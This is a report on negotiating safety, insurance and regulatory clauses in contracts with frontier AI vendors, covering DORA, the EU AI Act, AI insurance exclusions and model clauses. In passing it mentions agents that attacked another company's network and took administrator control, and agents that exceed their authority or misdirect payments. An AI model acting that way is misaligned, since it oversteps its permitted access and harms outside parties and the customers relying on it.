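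**Published notice** would require the vendor to announce that it had broken the promise. Of these remedies, it does the most for outsiders, who could then take their own precautions, and it costs the vendor little money. But clause 10 of the standard agreement forbids either side to make public statements about the agreement or their relationship without written permission, so a customer that left over safety would risk a breach by publicly explaining why. The confidentiality clause could also prevent the customer from volunteering the vendor's documents to a regulator, unless a law protects the disclosure. A vendor can fairly object to publishing an unresolved allegation, so the duty should begin only when the vendor admits the breach or an arbitrator finds one.

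### A sample remedies clause

The following text assumes that the order form already contains safety promises, such as those on the framework, incident notice and outside evaluation.

> (1) "Safety Breach" means a failure by Vendor or its affiliates to keep a commitment listed in the Schedule, unless Vendor corrects it within 30 days and before it affects the release of a model. (2) Within 90 days after learning of a Safety Breach, Customer may (a) end all or part of this Order Form, or (b) continue at the same prices with no further minimum commitment. (3) Ending this Order Form under paragraph 2 is termination for cause. Customer will owe only for services it has used. Vendor will refund unused prepaid fees and credits, and will continue the services at the same prices for up to 180 days if Customer asks. (4) Vendor will pay Customer the sum stated in the Schedule, which is the parties'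 reasonable estimate of Customer's costs of retesting, outside advice and legal review. (5) Customer need not indemnify Vendor against a claim to the extent that a Safety Breach caused it. (6) Damages alone would not be a sufficient remedy for a Safety Breach. An arbitrator may order Vendor to perform, and Customer may ask a court for temporary relief. (7) Within 14 days after Vendor admits a Safety Breach or an arbitrator finds one, Vendor will publish a description of it. Customer may then refer to it publicly, and may report a suspected Safety Breach to a public authority at any time. (8) Vendor's duties to report incidents that occurred during the term continue for two years after the term ends.

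Paragraph 1 would excuse a lapse like the evaluation that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024, if the delay had not affected a release. Paragraph 8 is necessary because the clauses listed as remaining in force after OpenAI's agreement ends do not include a duty to tell former customers anything. Anthropic took three months to find its earliest 2026 incident, and a customer could easily have left in that time.

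Under paragraphs 2 to 4, the insurer would owe $1.5 million, less the fixed payment of $250,000, if it moved within three months. It could instead keep using the model at the old price during the second year and leave when a replacement was ready.

A vendor that has counted the remaining $6 million as expected income will dislike any right to exit. But unlike a right to leave for convenience, this one depends on the vendor's conduct, so the vendor can protect the income by keeping the commitments in the schedule. A fairer concern is that the customer could leave and refuse to pay while the parties still dispute whether a breach happened. They could agree that the customer pays the disputed amount into escrow until an arbitrator decides. If the vendor insists on cutting the list, the buyer should give up paragraph 4, the fixed payment, before paragraphs 2, 3 and 5, because it is the hardest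 to defend in law and worth the least in the example.

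## Requiring the vendor to carry insurance

A customer that wins a refund or damages still depends on the vendor being able to pay. An insurance clause requires the vendor to hold a stated type and amount of cover, so that an insurer can help pay. The clause could also improve safety, because an insurer that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to check how the vendor prevents one. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay most claims themselves, so a customer concerned about safety should care more about the insurer's checks than its payout.

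### What software contracts usually require

Business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they have insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Software contracts commonly require three types of policy. Commercial general liability covers injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) covers customers' losses when a service fails, and cyber insurance covers break-ins and data leaks. Customers in larger deals often ask for $1 million of general liability coverage per claim and $5 million or $10 million of each of the others. TermScout's standard questions for rating software contracts include the vendor's insurance commitments, according to its *Contract Clause Database* (2026).

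OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's Commercial Terms do not appear to require the vendor to carry any insurance, so a buyer would have to add that requirement to an order form or a signed amendment. A vendor might easily agree to list the ordinary business policies it already holds, but that would do little for safety because insurers did not design those policies for AI, and some now want to exclude AI from them.

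### From the clause to the vendor's safeguards

A bank's order form might require the vendor to carry $50 million of insurance for harm caused by its models. Several conditions must be met before the clause changes how the vendor behaves.

The vendor may find that no insurer sells that much cover, or it may buy a policy that excludes the harm the bank had in mind. It could also use a captive, an insurance company it owns, which would satisfy a loosely worded clause without any outsider examining the vendor. Even a good policy usually has one total limit for the year, shared among everyone with a claim. If a single fault harmed 1,000 customers equally, a $50 million limit would give each $50,000.

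The insurer must then examine the vendor. It might test the model, or send the vendor a questionnaire and rely on the responses. It will concentrate on losses it expects to pay for, so if the policy covers wrong answers from the model, the insurer has little reason to ask about biological weapons.

The insurer's findings must also affect the price or the conditions of cover. Price alone is a weak incentive for a large vendor. If the policy cost $2.5 million a year and better safeguards halved that, the vendor would save $1.25 million, which is little to a company like OpenAI, which had raised $60 billion from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). A condition is a stronger incentive. For example, the insurer could refuse to cover agents unless the vendor monitors them.

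Finally, the vendor must have something to lose if the insurer withdraws. The bank can make loss of cover a ground for ending the contract, but it also has to find out that the cover has ended. Customers normally receive a certificate of insurance, a one-page summary that gives them no rights under the policy, and the insurer may cancel without telling them.

The bank also needs to know why the cover ended. A cancellation is a useful warning about the vendor if the insurer cancelled because the vendor switched off its monitoring, but not if every insurer stopped covering AI in the same month. A vendor would reasonably refuse a clause that let all its customers leave at once because the insurance market had changed.

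### Exclusions in ordinary policies

In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported. WR Berkley proposed excluding any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form.

Standard wording followed in January 2026. Verisk, a company whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts forms that insurers across the US use, issued three exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* sets out their scope:

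| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI as any machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", which covers every model discussed here. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, which could include cases where the model played only a small part.

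Insurers can choose whether to add AI exclusion forms to a policy, so the number of filings overstates how much cover has disappeared. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their use so far as limited. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts the standard forms automatically. One specialist quoted by Carrier Management (2026) expected rapid adoption but thought nobody would know its extent until policies came up for renewal. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover.

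Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls into this "silent" category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* article. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber, errors and omissions, property and directors' policies may each cover some AI losses. If a contract requires only "general liability insurance", the vendor's policy may therefore cover AI this year and exclude it after the next renewal, without the vendor breaching the contract.

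The exclusions also affect the buyer's own insurance. Suppose a shop's chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, falsely accuses a local electrician of fraud. With CG 40 48 in its policy, the shop would have no general liability cover for the claim. If the electrician also sued OpenAI, the shop could have to pay OpenAI's costs under the uncapped indemnity in clause 13.2.

### Specialist cover and certification

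A few companies sell policies written for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. CSIS also lists Armilla AI, Testudo, CFC and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) as specialists, and puts the highest limits in this market at $25 million to $50 million for each insured company. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, and Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI before offering cover.

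The specialist policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If a vendor replaced that model, as vendors often do within two years, the policy might not cover the new one. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the insured company cannot explain. That exclusion could leave a frontier model uncovered, since Anthropic acknowledges that developers cannot fully control a model's behaviour.

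AIUC goes furthest in linking insurance to safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers six kinds of business risk, including data privacy, and requires limits on what data an agent can access, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. A company that meets the standard can buy insurance for its agents. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first to do so, after a certification process with more than 5,000 adversarial tests.

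AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited outside auditors collect the evidence. It therefore earns money when companies pass. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies they rated paid them. Unlike the agencies, AIUC also has a reason to be strict, because it loses money if the agents it certifies cause insured losses. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and how much it passes to the larger insurers behind it, which a buyer should ask about.

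The certificate also concerns an agent in a business setting, so it gives good evidence about a voice agent that handles refunds but little about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. According to Insurance Journal (2025), another person familiar with the policy put the figure significantly lower, but everyone the Financial Times spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive insurer. It also had ordinary business insurance (Criddle and Harris, 2025, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*).

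In the documents for its stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the cost of insuring its directors was rising, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also warns that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that it might be unable to insure some AI risks "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have reason to emphasize risks in such filings, because investors who lose money may sue over risks they were not told about. An IPO specialist told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that long lists of risks are common. But insurers also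 describe a shortage of cover. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

The table compares these amounts with a $50 million policy, the most a specialist is likely to offer.

| Amount | What it measures | Multiple of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $110 million or more | Wolf River Electric's claim against Google over false statements in an AI-generated search summary | At least 2 |
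| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover in 2025, a disputed figure | Up to 6 |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement | 30 |
| Tens of billions, perhaps hundreds | Potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies, as estimated by specialist insurers | 200 or more |

The last estimate comes from companies that sell AI insurance and benefit when customers worry. The copyright settlement is firmer evidence. It resolved one ordinary lawsuit and was thirty times the specialist limit.

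### Insurers as private regulators

The case for the clause rests largely on how insurers have shaped safety standards in other industries. Fire insurance underwriters founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building law. Insurers also grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and price their policies accordingly. Car insurers funded the institute whose crash-test ratings influenced vehicle design. CSIS argues that insurers often impose standards on a new industry before legislators can, because a company that cannot get insurance usually cannot do business.

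Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record is mixed. Insurers began to exclude cyber losses from ordinary policies in the late 1990s, and a separate market developed in the 2010s. According to CSIS, insurers' questionnaires became the working checklist for corporate security, but the market took about twenty years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers claimed. When insurers asked whether a company backed up its files, many companies probably started doing so, but the insurers often had to trust the answer. This would be a serious weakness for AI, where buyers already struggle to learn what happens inside a vendor.

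Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, writing in Lawfare, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages safety. LawAI, a research institute, replied that there is "considerable room" for insurers to reduce harm but agreed that many conditions would have to be met first. They differ mostly on how likely that is.

A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be rare and enormously expensive, like a nuclear accident, whereas fires are frequent and an inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) describes how nuclear insurers employ specialised engineers to inspect power plants regularly. The paper points out that competing insurers normally underinvest in safety research because their rivals benefit too. Insurers of catastrophic AI risk would probably have to pool their money to offer cover at all,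 which would remove that obstacle.

A single buyer cannot create such a pool with a contract clause. The paper recommends that the law require developers to insure against catastrophes, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a "narrow, deep and restrictive" mandate over a broad, shallow and permissive one. Thousands of customers each asking for a few million dollars of general cover would probably produce something closer to the broad, shallow kind. CSIS wants the US government to share catastrophic losses with insurers and to license independent bodies that verify companies' safeguards. If that happened, a contract clause could require the vendor to take part.

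### Thin data, huge losses and careless vendors

Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have few reliable records of serious AI incidents, as EconoFact notes. Without such records, an insurer cannot tell how much a particular safeguard is worth, so it may charge careful and careless vendors the same. CSIS proposes a federal incident database. Buyers could help a little by giving their insurers the incident notices they receive, which the sample notice clause allows.

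Even with more data, insurers would still face correlated losses. Insurance works because most policyholders have no claim in a given year, but one fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of companies on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error.

Insurance may also make a vendor less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by monitoring the vendor and basing prices on risk. The danger is modest at current limits, since a vendor with $50 million of cover and a $1.5 billion liability would still pay about 97% of the loss itself. But an insurer with only $50 million at risk is unlikely to spend much on inspecting the vendor. Higher limits would increase both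 the insurer's interest in safety and the vendor's temptation to rely on the cover.

The threat of losing cover can also discourage people from reporting safety problems. David Sacks, a member of the White House's new AI task force, suggested giving the September accord force by letting insurers refuse cover to directors, in some circumstances, because of a safety problem reported internally under the accord. This would give directors a strong reason to fix known problems, but also a reason to prefer that problems go unrecorded.

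### What a useful clause would require

A buyer can draft around some of these failures. The amount in the schedule should be one that insurers actually sell.

> (1) During the term and for three years afterwards, Vendor will carry the amount of insurance stated in the Schedule, with an insurer that Vendor and its affiliates do not own. (2) The policy will cover claims by Customer and third parties for harm caused by Vendor's models, including harm from models in testing and harm from actions that no person directed. It will cover each model Customer uses. (3) Each year Vendor will give Customer a certificate, the wording of any exclusion that concerns AI, and a statement of whether it has met every safety condition the insurer imposed. (4) Vendor will notify Customer within 10 days if an insurer cancels, refuses to renew, adds an exclusion that concerns AI, or reduces the limit. (5) Customer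 may end this Order Form for cause if an insurer takes any of these steps because of Vendor's safeguards or inaccurate answers, or if Vendor does not restore the cover within 60 days although comparable developers can buy it. (6) Vendor's liability to Customer for an insured loss will be the greater of the liability cap and the amount the insurer pays for that loss.

The three further years in paragraph 1 matter because E&O and cyber policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Paragraph 5 protects the vendor if insurers across the market stop offering the coverage.

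Paragraph 6 is the most important one for a buyer. Insurance pays only what the vendor legally owes, so without this paragraph, a customer that had paid the vendor $4 million in the previous twelve months could recover at most $4 million on most claims because of the twelve-month cap, even if the vendor held a $50 million policy.

Paragraph 2 covers unreleased models and undirected actions because of cases like the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reported that insurers were unsure whether an autonomous system fits their definition of an attacker. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British disputes firm Stewarts, concludes that a victim's cyber policy may well pay, because such policies usually respond to unauthorised access whoever or whatever is behind it. The developer is less likely to be covered, because its cyber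 policy will not automatically cover an attack on someone else, and its E&O policy generally requires a wrongful act by the developer, which may be hard to establish if the agent acted on its own.

Requiring the vendor to carry insurance suits harms that are fairly common, cost up to tens of millions of dollars, and have a clear victim with a claim against the vendor, such as when an agent leaks a client's files or breaks into another company's server. For smaller losses, a buyer may do better with its own policy. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized US businesses cover for agents that exceed their authority or misdirect payments, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

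The clause protects much less against deliberate misuse. If a foreign government's hackers used a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might be unable to prove that the vendor was at fault, and its own cyber policy would probably exclude a state-sponsored attack. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the losses would quickly exceed the limit of any policy on sale. An insurer whose loss is capped at $50 million would lose as much from a $50 million data leak as from that epidemic, and because the leak is far more likely, the insurer has more financial reason to prevent it.

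## Clauses supplied by law and by model contracts

The law requires some buyers to obtain certain terms, so they do not have to persuade a vendor that those terms are reasonable. A European bank, for example, can tell a vendor that its regulator expects a right of audit. Other buyers can start from model clauses, which public bodies and professional groups publish for anyone to use. A legal requirement or a model clause supports a buyer's request better than its own lawyer's opinion does. But most of these terms concern the reliability of a service or the fairness of one application, and very few deal with dangerous capabilities.

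### What EU financial firms must obtain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It is meant to keep them operating when their technology fails or is attacked. Much of that technology comes from outside suppliers, so Article 30 lists the terms a financial firm must have in its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. Access to a hosted AI model will normally count as an ICT service.

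Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, every such contract must require the supplier to help with any incident related to its service, free or at a price fixed in advance. The supplier must also cooperate with the firm's regulators and return the firm's data in an accessible form when the contract ends. The contract must set out termination rights and minimum notice periods.

Further terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", which roughly means one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. An insurer that relies on a model to decide claims might reach that threshold. One that uses a model to draft marketing copy would not. For critical functions, the contract must also include:

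- notice of any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet agreed service levels;
- "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator;
- the supplier's participation in threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers;
- a transition period during which the service continues while the firm moves to another supplier or its own systems.

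OpenAI's standard agreement falls well short of this list. It gives customers audit reports but no right to inspect the service, it has no transition period, and its ban on bypassing safeguards could rule out a penetration test. Article 30 also requires the full contract to be one written document in a durable format, so a firm should be wary of terms that consist of links to web pages the vendor can edit. The one concession to the vendor is that if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance, which could presumably be a shared audit.

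The list does much less for safety in the wider sense. Suppose a Dublin insurer was using an OpenAI model to decide claims when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the list's terms, OpenAI would not have had to help the insurer with the incident, because the attack was unrelated to the service the insurer received. Nor would it have had to notify the insurer, since it could still meet its service levels.

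The insurer might have had a better argument for leaving. Article 28 of DORA requires that a firm be able to terminate on several grounds, including documented weakness in the supplier's overall management of ICT risk. Agents taking administrator control of an internal system would be good evidence of such weakness. But the article does not settle whether the insurer would still owe its minimum commitment, so the order form should specify this.

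The audit right also probably does not cover a model's dangerous capabilities. Article 30 grants it for monitoring the supplier's "performance", and a vendor could argue that a model performs its service well even if it might help someone build a weapon. A financial firm that wants reports from outside evaluators should ask for them explicitly.

### Supervisors' interest in frontier models

On 31 July 2026, the three EU authorities that supervise banking, insurance and securities markets issued a joint statement on the ICT risks of frontier AI models. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that the statement creates no new legal duties for vendors. The statement encourages financial firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage cyber risk, partly because attackers can use such models to find security flaws faster.

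Goodwin expects firms to pass this pressure on to vendors by asking about the governance of model development, known limitations and failure modes, incident reporting, and reliance on subcontractors. The first two subjects go beyond Article 30. This is a prediction, but Goodwin has advised suppliers on DORA demands for several years. It also advises vendors to insist that demands be proportionate, since DORA lets firms adjust their measures to their size and the risk of the service. For example, a vendor could reasonably refuse a small broker's demand for an on-site inspection of a tool that summarises meetings.

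DORA also lets the three authorities oversee a supplier directly once they designate it as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, from November 2025, included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic could be added later, because the criteria include financial firms' indirect reliance on a supplier through subcontracting, and many banks reach frontier models through those cloud firms. The authorities assess a designated supplier's security, testing, audits and incident reporting. The results go to the supervisors, not to the supplier's customers.

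### Vendors' addenda for financial customers

Many suppliers meet Article 30 with a standard addendum. Microsoft publishes a document that maps its contracts to each provision of the article and to the EU's technical standards on subcontracting. The German translation company DeepL says on its *DORA Addendum* page that three documents together satisfy the article. The main agreement covers service levels and liability, the data processing addendum covers audit rights and subcontractors that handle personal data, and the DORA addendum covers ICT requirements, termination and cooperation.

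Even small AI companies have DORA addenda. Cogny, which sells AI-powered marketing tools, has a *DORA Addendum* (2026) that prevails over its main terms but applies only to its Cloud tier. Cogny does not offer its cheaper self-service tier to financial firms for regulated functions. Any vendor can limit its exposure this way, so a bank whose staff sign up for the wrong plan may have none of the terms its regulator expects.

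OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish a DORA addendum, although either may offer one to banks on request. A bank that buys OpenAI's models through Azure gets Microsoft's terms, which is a good reason to choose that route, but those terms bind only Microsoft.

Companies outside finance cannot normally rely on these addenda. Cogny's, for example, applies only to customers that are "financial entities" under DORA. A hospital could still ask a vendor for the same terms. The vendor has already worked out how to handle inspections and transition periods for banks, so it would have difficulty arguing that they are impractical.

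The European Commission has worked on its own standard clauses under the Data Act. They were due before 12 September 2025 and would cover exit, termination, security, liability and the risk of one-sided amendments. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, expected them to be useful for DORA contracts too, although the Commission did not design them for that purpose. Article 30 of DORA requires both parties to consider standard clauses from public authorities when they negotiate, so a financial firm can insist that a vendor at least discuss the Commission's wording once it is final.

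### The written agreement under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies a component of it. High-risk systems include those that employers use for recruitment and those that lenders use to judge creditworthiness. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

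The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. In the earlier example of a recruitment tool, the duty binds the software company that sells the tool and OpenAI, whose model scores the applicants. The employer is not a party to the agreement. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which suggests that legislators meant the duty to cover model vendors. Article 25(4) does not apply to a law firm that uses ChatGPT to summarise documents, because the firm is not building a high-risk system.

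A customer can become a provider without intending to. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that a company may take on the provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies another company's system. A bank that put its own name on the recruitment tool could therefore need its own agreement with the tool's suppliers.

The duty does not yet apply, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A two-year order form signed now would still be in force in December 2027. The sanction is also weak, because Article 25(4) is not among the duties that carry the Act's standard fines, although member states can set their own penalties.

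The software company needs this agreement because the Act otherwise gives it little information about the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, explains that the Act's Annex XI requires detailed documentation of the model's design and training, which goes only to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities. Companies that build on the model get the shorter set of information listed in Annex XII, and the EU's code of practice largely keeps that division.

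The researchers turned the Act's requirements for a recruitment system into 94 checklist items and 488 questions to show how much a provider must account for. One question is whether errors in a third party's system could cause faults in the provider's own, and the paper gives an unannounced model update as an example of this risk. The researchers did not test how many of the questions a software company could answer from a vendor's published documents. The company can answer some of them alone because they concern its own data and staff. But a company that cannot see how a model was trained will struggle to explain why the tool ranks one applicant above another.

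Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. It had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote. Until it does, the software company has to draft its own, and it could add the following to its order form with the model vendor:

> (1) For the systems listed in the Schedule, Vendor will give Customer the information, technical access and assistance that Customer reasonably needs to comply with the EU AI Act. This includes each model's known limitations, Vendor's test results relevant to the listed uses, and at least 60 days' notice of any change likely to affect them. (2) If Vendor withholds a trade secret, it will disclose the information in confidence to an independent assessor named in the Schedule, who will tell Customer whether it affects Customer's compliance. (3) If the AI Office publishes model terms for such agreements, the parties will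 adopt them within 60 days, except where this Order Form protects Customer better. (4) If Customer cannot lawfully sell a listed system because Vendor has not provided what this clause requires, Customer may end this Order Form and will owe nothing for the remaining term.

A vendor might respond by declaring its model unsuitable for high-risk uses. That would be more useful to the software company than silence, because the company would learn before launch that it needed another model.

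### The main model clauses

The EU's model contractual clauses for public bodies that buy AI are the best-known set in Europe. A network of procurement specialists drafted them with the Commission's support, published a first version in 2023 and revised it in March 2025 to match the final text of the AI Act. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy into promises by the supplier. It leaves price, liability and similar matters to the main contract. A lighter version covers other systems.

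The Society for Computers and Law, a British association of technology lawyers, also offers sample clauses. According to Punzi and colleagues, these help the parties allocate responsibilities and demonstrate compliance under the AI Act. Common Paper and Bonterms, which publish free standard terms for cloud software, have also issued AI terms, but these mainly cover who may train on the customer's data and who owns the output.

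*Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, by Lutz, Rubin and colleagues, is a template for American buyers that the American Bar Association's magazine Business Law Today published in 2024. It attaches to the buyer's existing master services agreement, the general contract covering all of the supplier's work for the buyer. The supplier promises to test the system for bias and harm to individuals before supplying it, to comply with laws on developing AI, and to carry at least $5 million of cyber insurance per incident.

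The table sets the two most relevant texts beside Article 30 of DORA.

| Subject | DORA, critical functions | EU clauses for public buyers, high-risk version | Business Law Today addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's safety framework | Not covered | Not covered, though the supplier must run a risk management system for the product | Only rules from an industry body that already bind the service |
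| Safety incidents | Help with incidents related to the customer's service | Supplier must correct a system that stops meeting the clauses and tell the buyer | Supplier keeps an incident response process but need not notify the buyer |
| Outside evaluation | Audit by the customer, its auditor or its regulator | Audit by or for the buyer, of compliance with the clauses | None; the supplier does the testing |
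| Model changes | Notice if a change might affect service levels | System must keep meeting the clauses throughout the term | No notice |
| Termination | Termination rights, notice periods and a transition period | Left to the main contract | Unresolved infringement claim, or a court order that stops the buyer's use |

None of the three would have required a vendor to follow its published safety framework, or to tell customers that its agents had attacked somebody else's network. The addendum comes closest to covering harm to outsiders, with a warranty that the system will not "cause any Harm". It defines harm to include emotional distress and any economic loss to a person or company, so a single wrong answer that cost someone money would be a breach, and no frontier model vendor is likely to sign that. The addendum's infringement clause is more realistic. It lets the buyer terminate and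 recover the fees it has paid for the affected service if the supplier cannot resolve an infringement claim within thirty days. A buyer could use the same structure for broken safety promises.

The addendum defines the AI system as the supplier's "proprietary" technology, and only a drafting note suggests adding third-party systems. If a company buying software built on another company's model overlooks the note, its warranties could cover the software but not the model.

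### Whether private buyers use them

There is no good evidence that private companies use the model clauses in their contracts with frontier AI vendors. Punzi and colleagues call the EU clauses an emerging reference framework, and Lutz and colleagues offer their addendum as a template to customise, but neither names a company that has signed such a contract. Nobody seems to have published a count of these contracts. Okoro and Radeljić report that EU customers increasingly pass AI Act requirements to their suppliers through warranties, audit rights, incident notices and indemnities, but they give no figures and do not link those terms to any of the model clauses.

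Several features of the clauses may explain why they are little used. The EU set is written for a public body that is commissioning or buying one system with a defined purpose, so the parties can describe that purpose, the data and the expected accuracy in annexes. A company that buys general access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude for thousands of staff has no single purpose to describe, so its lawyers would have to leave most of the annexes blank.

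The EU clauses also regulate the finished application. That suits a city council buying software to sort benefit claims, and it could suit an employer buying the recruitment tool. But the software company that agreed to them would owe the employer documentation, audits and corrections that depend partly on OpenAI, and OpenAI's standard agreement gave the software company no matching rights. A careful software company would refuse the clauses or strike out any obligation it could not pass on to OpenAI.

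The way frontier models are sold is probably the largest obstacle to using model clauses. The American addendum is written for buyers that already have a master services agreement with the supplier, but most buyers of frontier models accept the vendor's standard agreement and cannot add to it on their own. Model clauses therefore help only buyers that can already get the vendor to negotiate. Lutz and colleagues seem to accept this, since their advice is for businesses that buy at the "enterprise level" or spend material sums.

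DORA produced a different result because it gave financial firms no choice. A bank cannot trade its audit right for a discount, and a vendor that refuses to grant the right cannot supply a critical function to any EU bank. Even a small company like Cogny found it worthwhile to write a DORA addendum.

### Regulators and unpredictable agents

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, draw a similar lesson from British financial regulation. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource IT to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers, which brought the suppliers indirectly under the regulator's rules.

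They expect this to be harder for agentic AI. They argue that providers "are likely to resist such terms" because the main risk, that an agent will do something nobody wanted or expected, is so hard to predict. They give no example of a vendor refusing a clause for this reason. Microsoft, which sells agents, funded the research, though the researchers take responsibility for their views. OpenAI's Service Terms, which make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, are consistent with the prediction.

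Unpredictability gives a vendor a strong reason to refuse to promise results. Section 9 of the American addendum makes the supplier liable for losses from reasonable use of the system, even when the cause is "unpredictable behavior of the AI System's algorithms". Neither a vendor nor its insurer could estimate what that promise would cost.

The unpredictability of agents is a much weaker reason to refuse promises about the vendor's own conduct. A vendor can promise to report within 72 hours that an agent has broken into an outside system without knowing in advance which agent will do it. It can also promise to let evaluators test the agent and let customers suspend their use of it. These promises are more valuable to the customer when the agent is hard to predict, so a buyer should ask for them before using its bargaining power on liability.

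Reed and colleagues also doubt that customers know what to ask for. A firm using an agent does not know what the developer discovered in testing, and the developer does not know how the firm will use the agent, so neither can easily specify the information the other needs. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on what firms should obtain from AI suppliers. Vendors would not have to provide it, but would find it harder to refuse in negotiations. This would help smaller firms most, because they could send a vendor the regulator's list instead of paying a specialist to write one.

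Britain may soon supervise some vendors directly. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and Reed and colleagues expect it to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. A designated vendor would have to submit yearly self-assessments and take part in scenario tests and incident exercises. The regime focuses on disruption to finance, so regulators might never examine a model's dangerous capabilities.

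## What negotiated agreements contain

A buyer without a regulator's backing gets a safety clause only if the vendor agrees to one. Outsiders can seldom check how often vendors agree, because contracts are normally confidential and news reports of large deals rarely go beyond price and length. For example, the only other detail SiliconANGLE could give about the January 2026 deal between ServiceNow and OpenAI was that its value will depend on how many ServiceNow customers use OpenAI's models.

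The best available evidence is the few contracts that have become public. Statistics on software contracts cover many more deals, but mostly with other kinds of vendors.

### Filings with the securities regulator

Companies listed in the United States must file their material contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They generally do not have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless they depend heavily on them. Few companies depend that heavily on buying access to a model, so the known filings that involve frontier developers concern shares and computing power.

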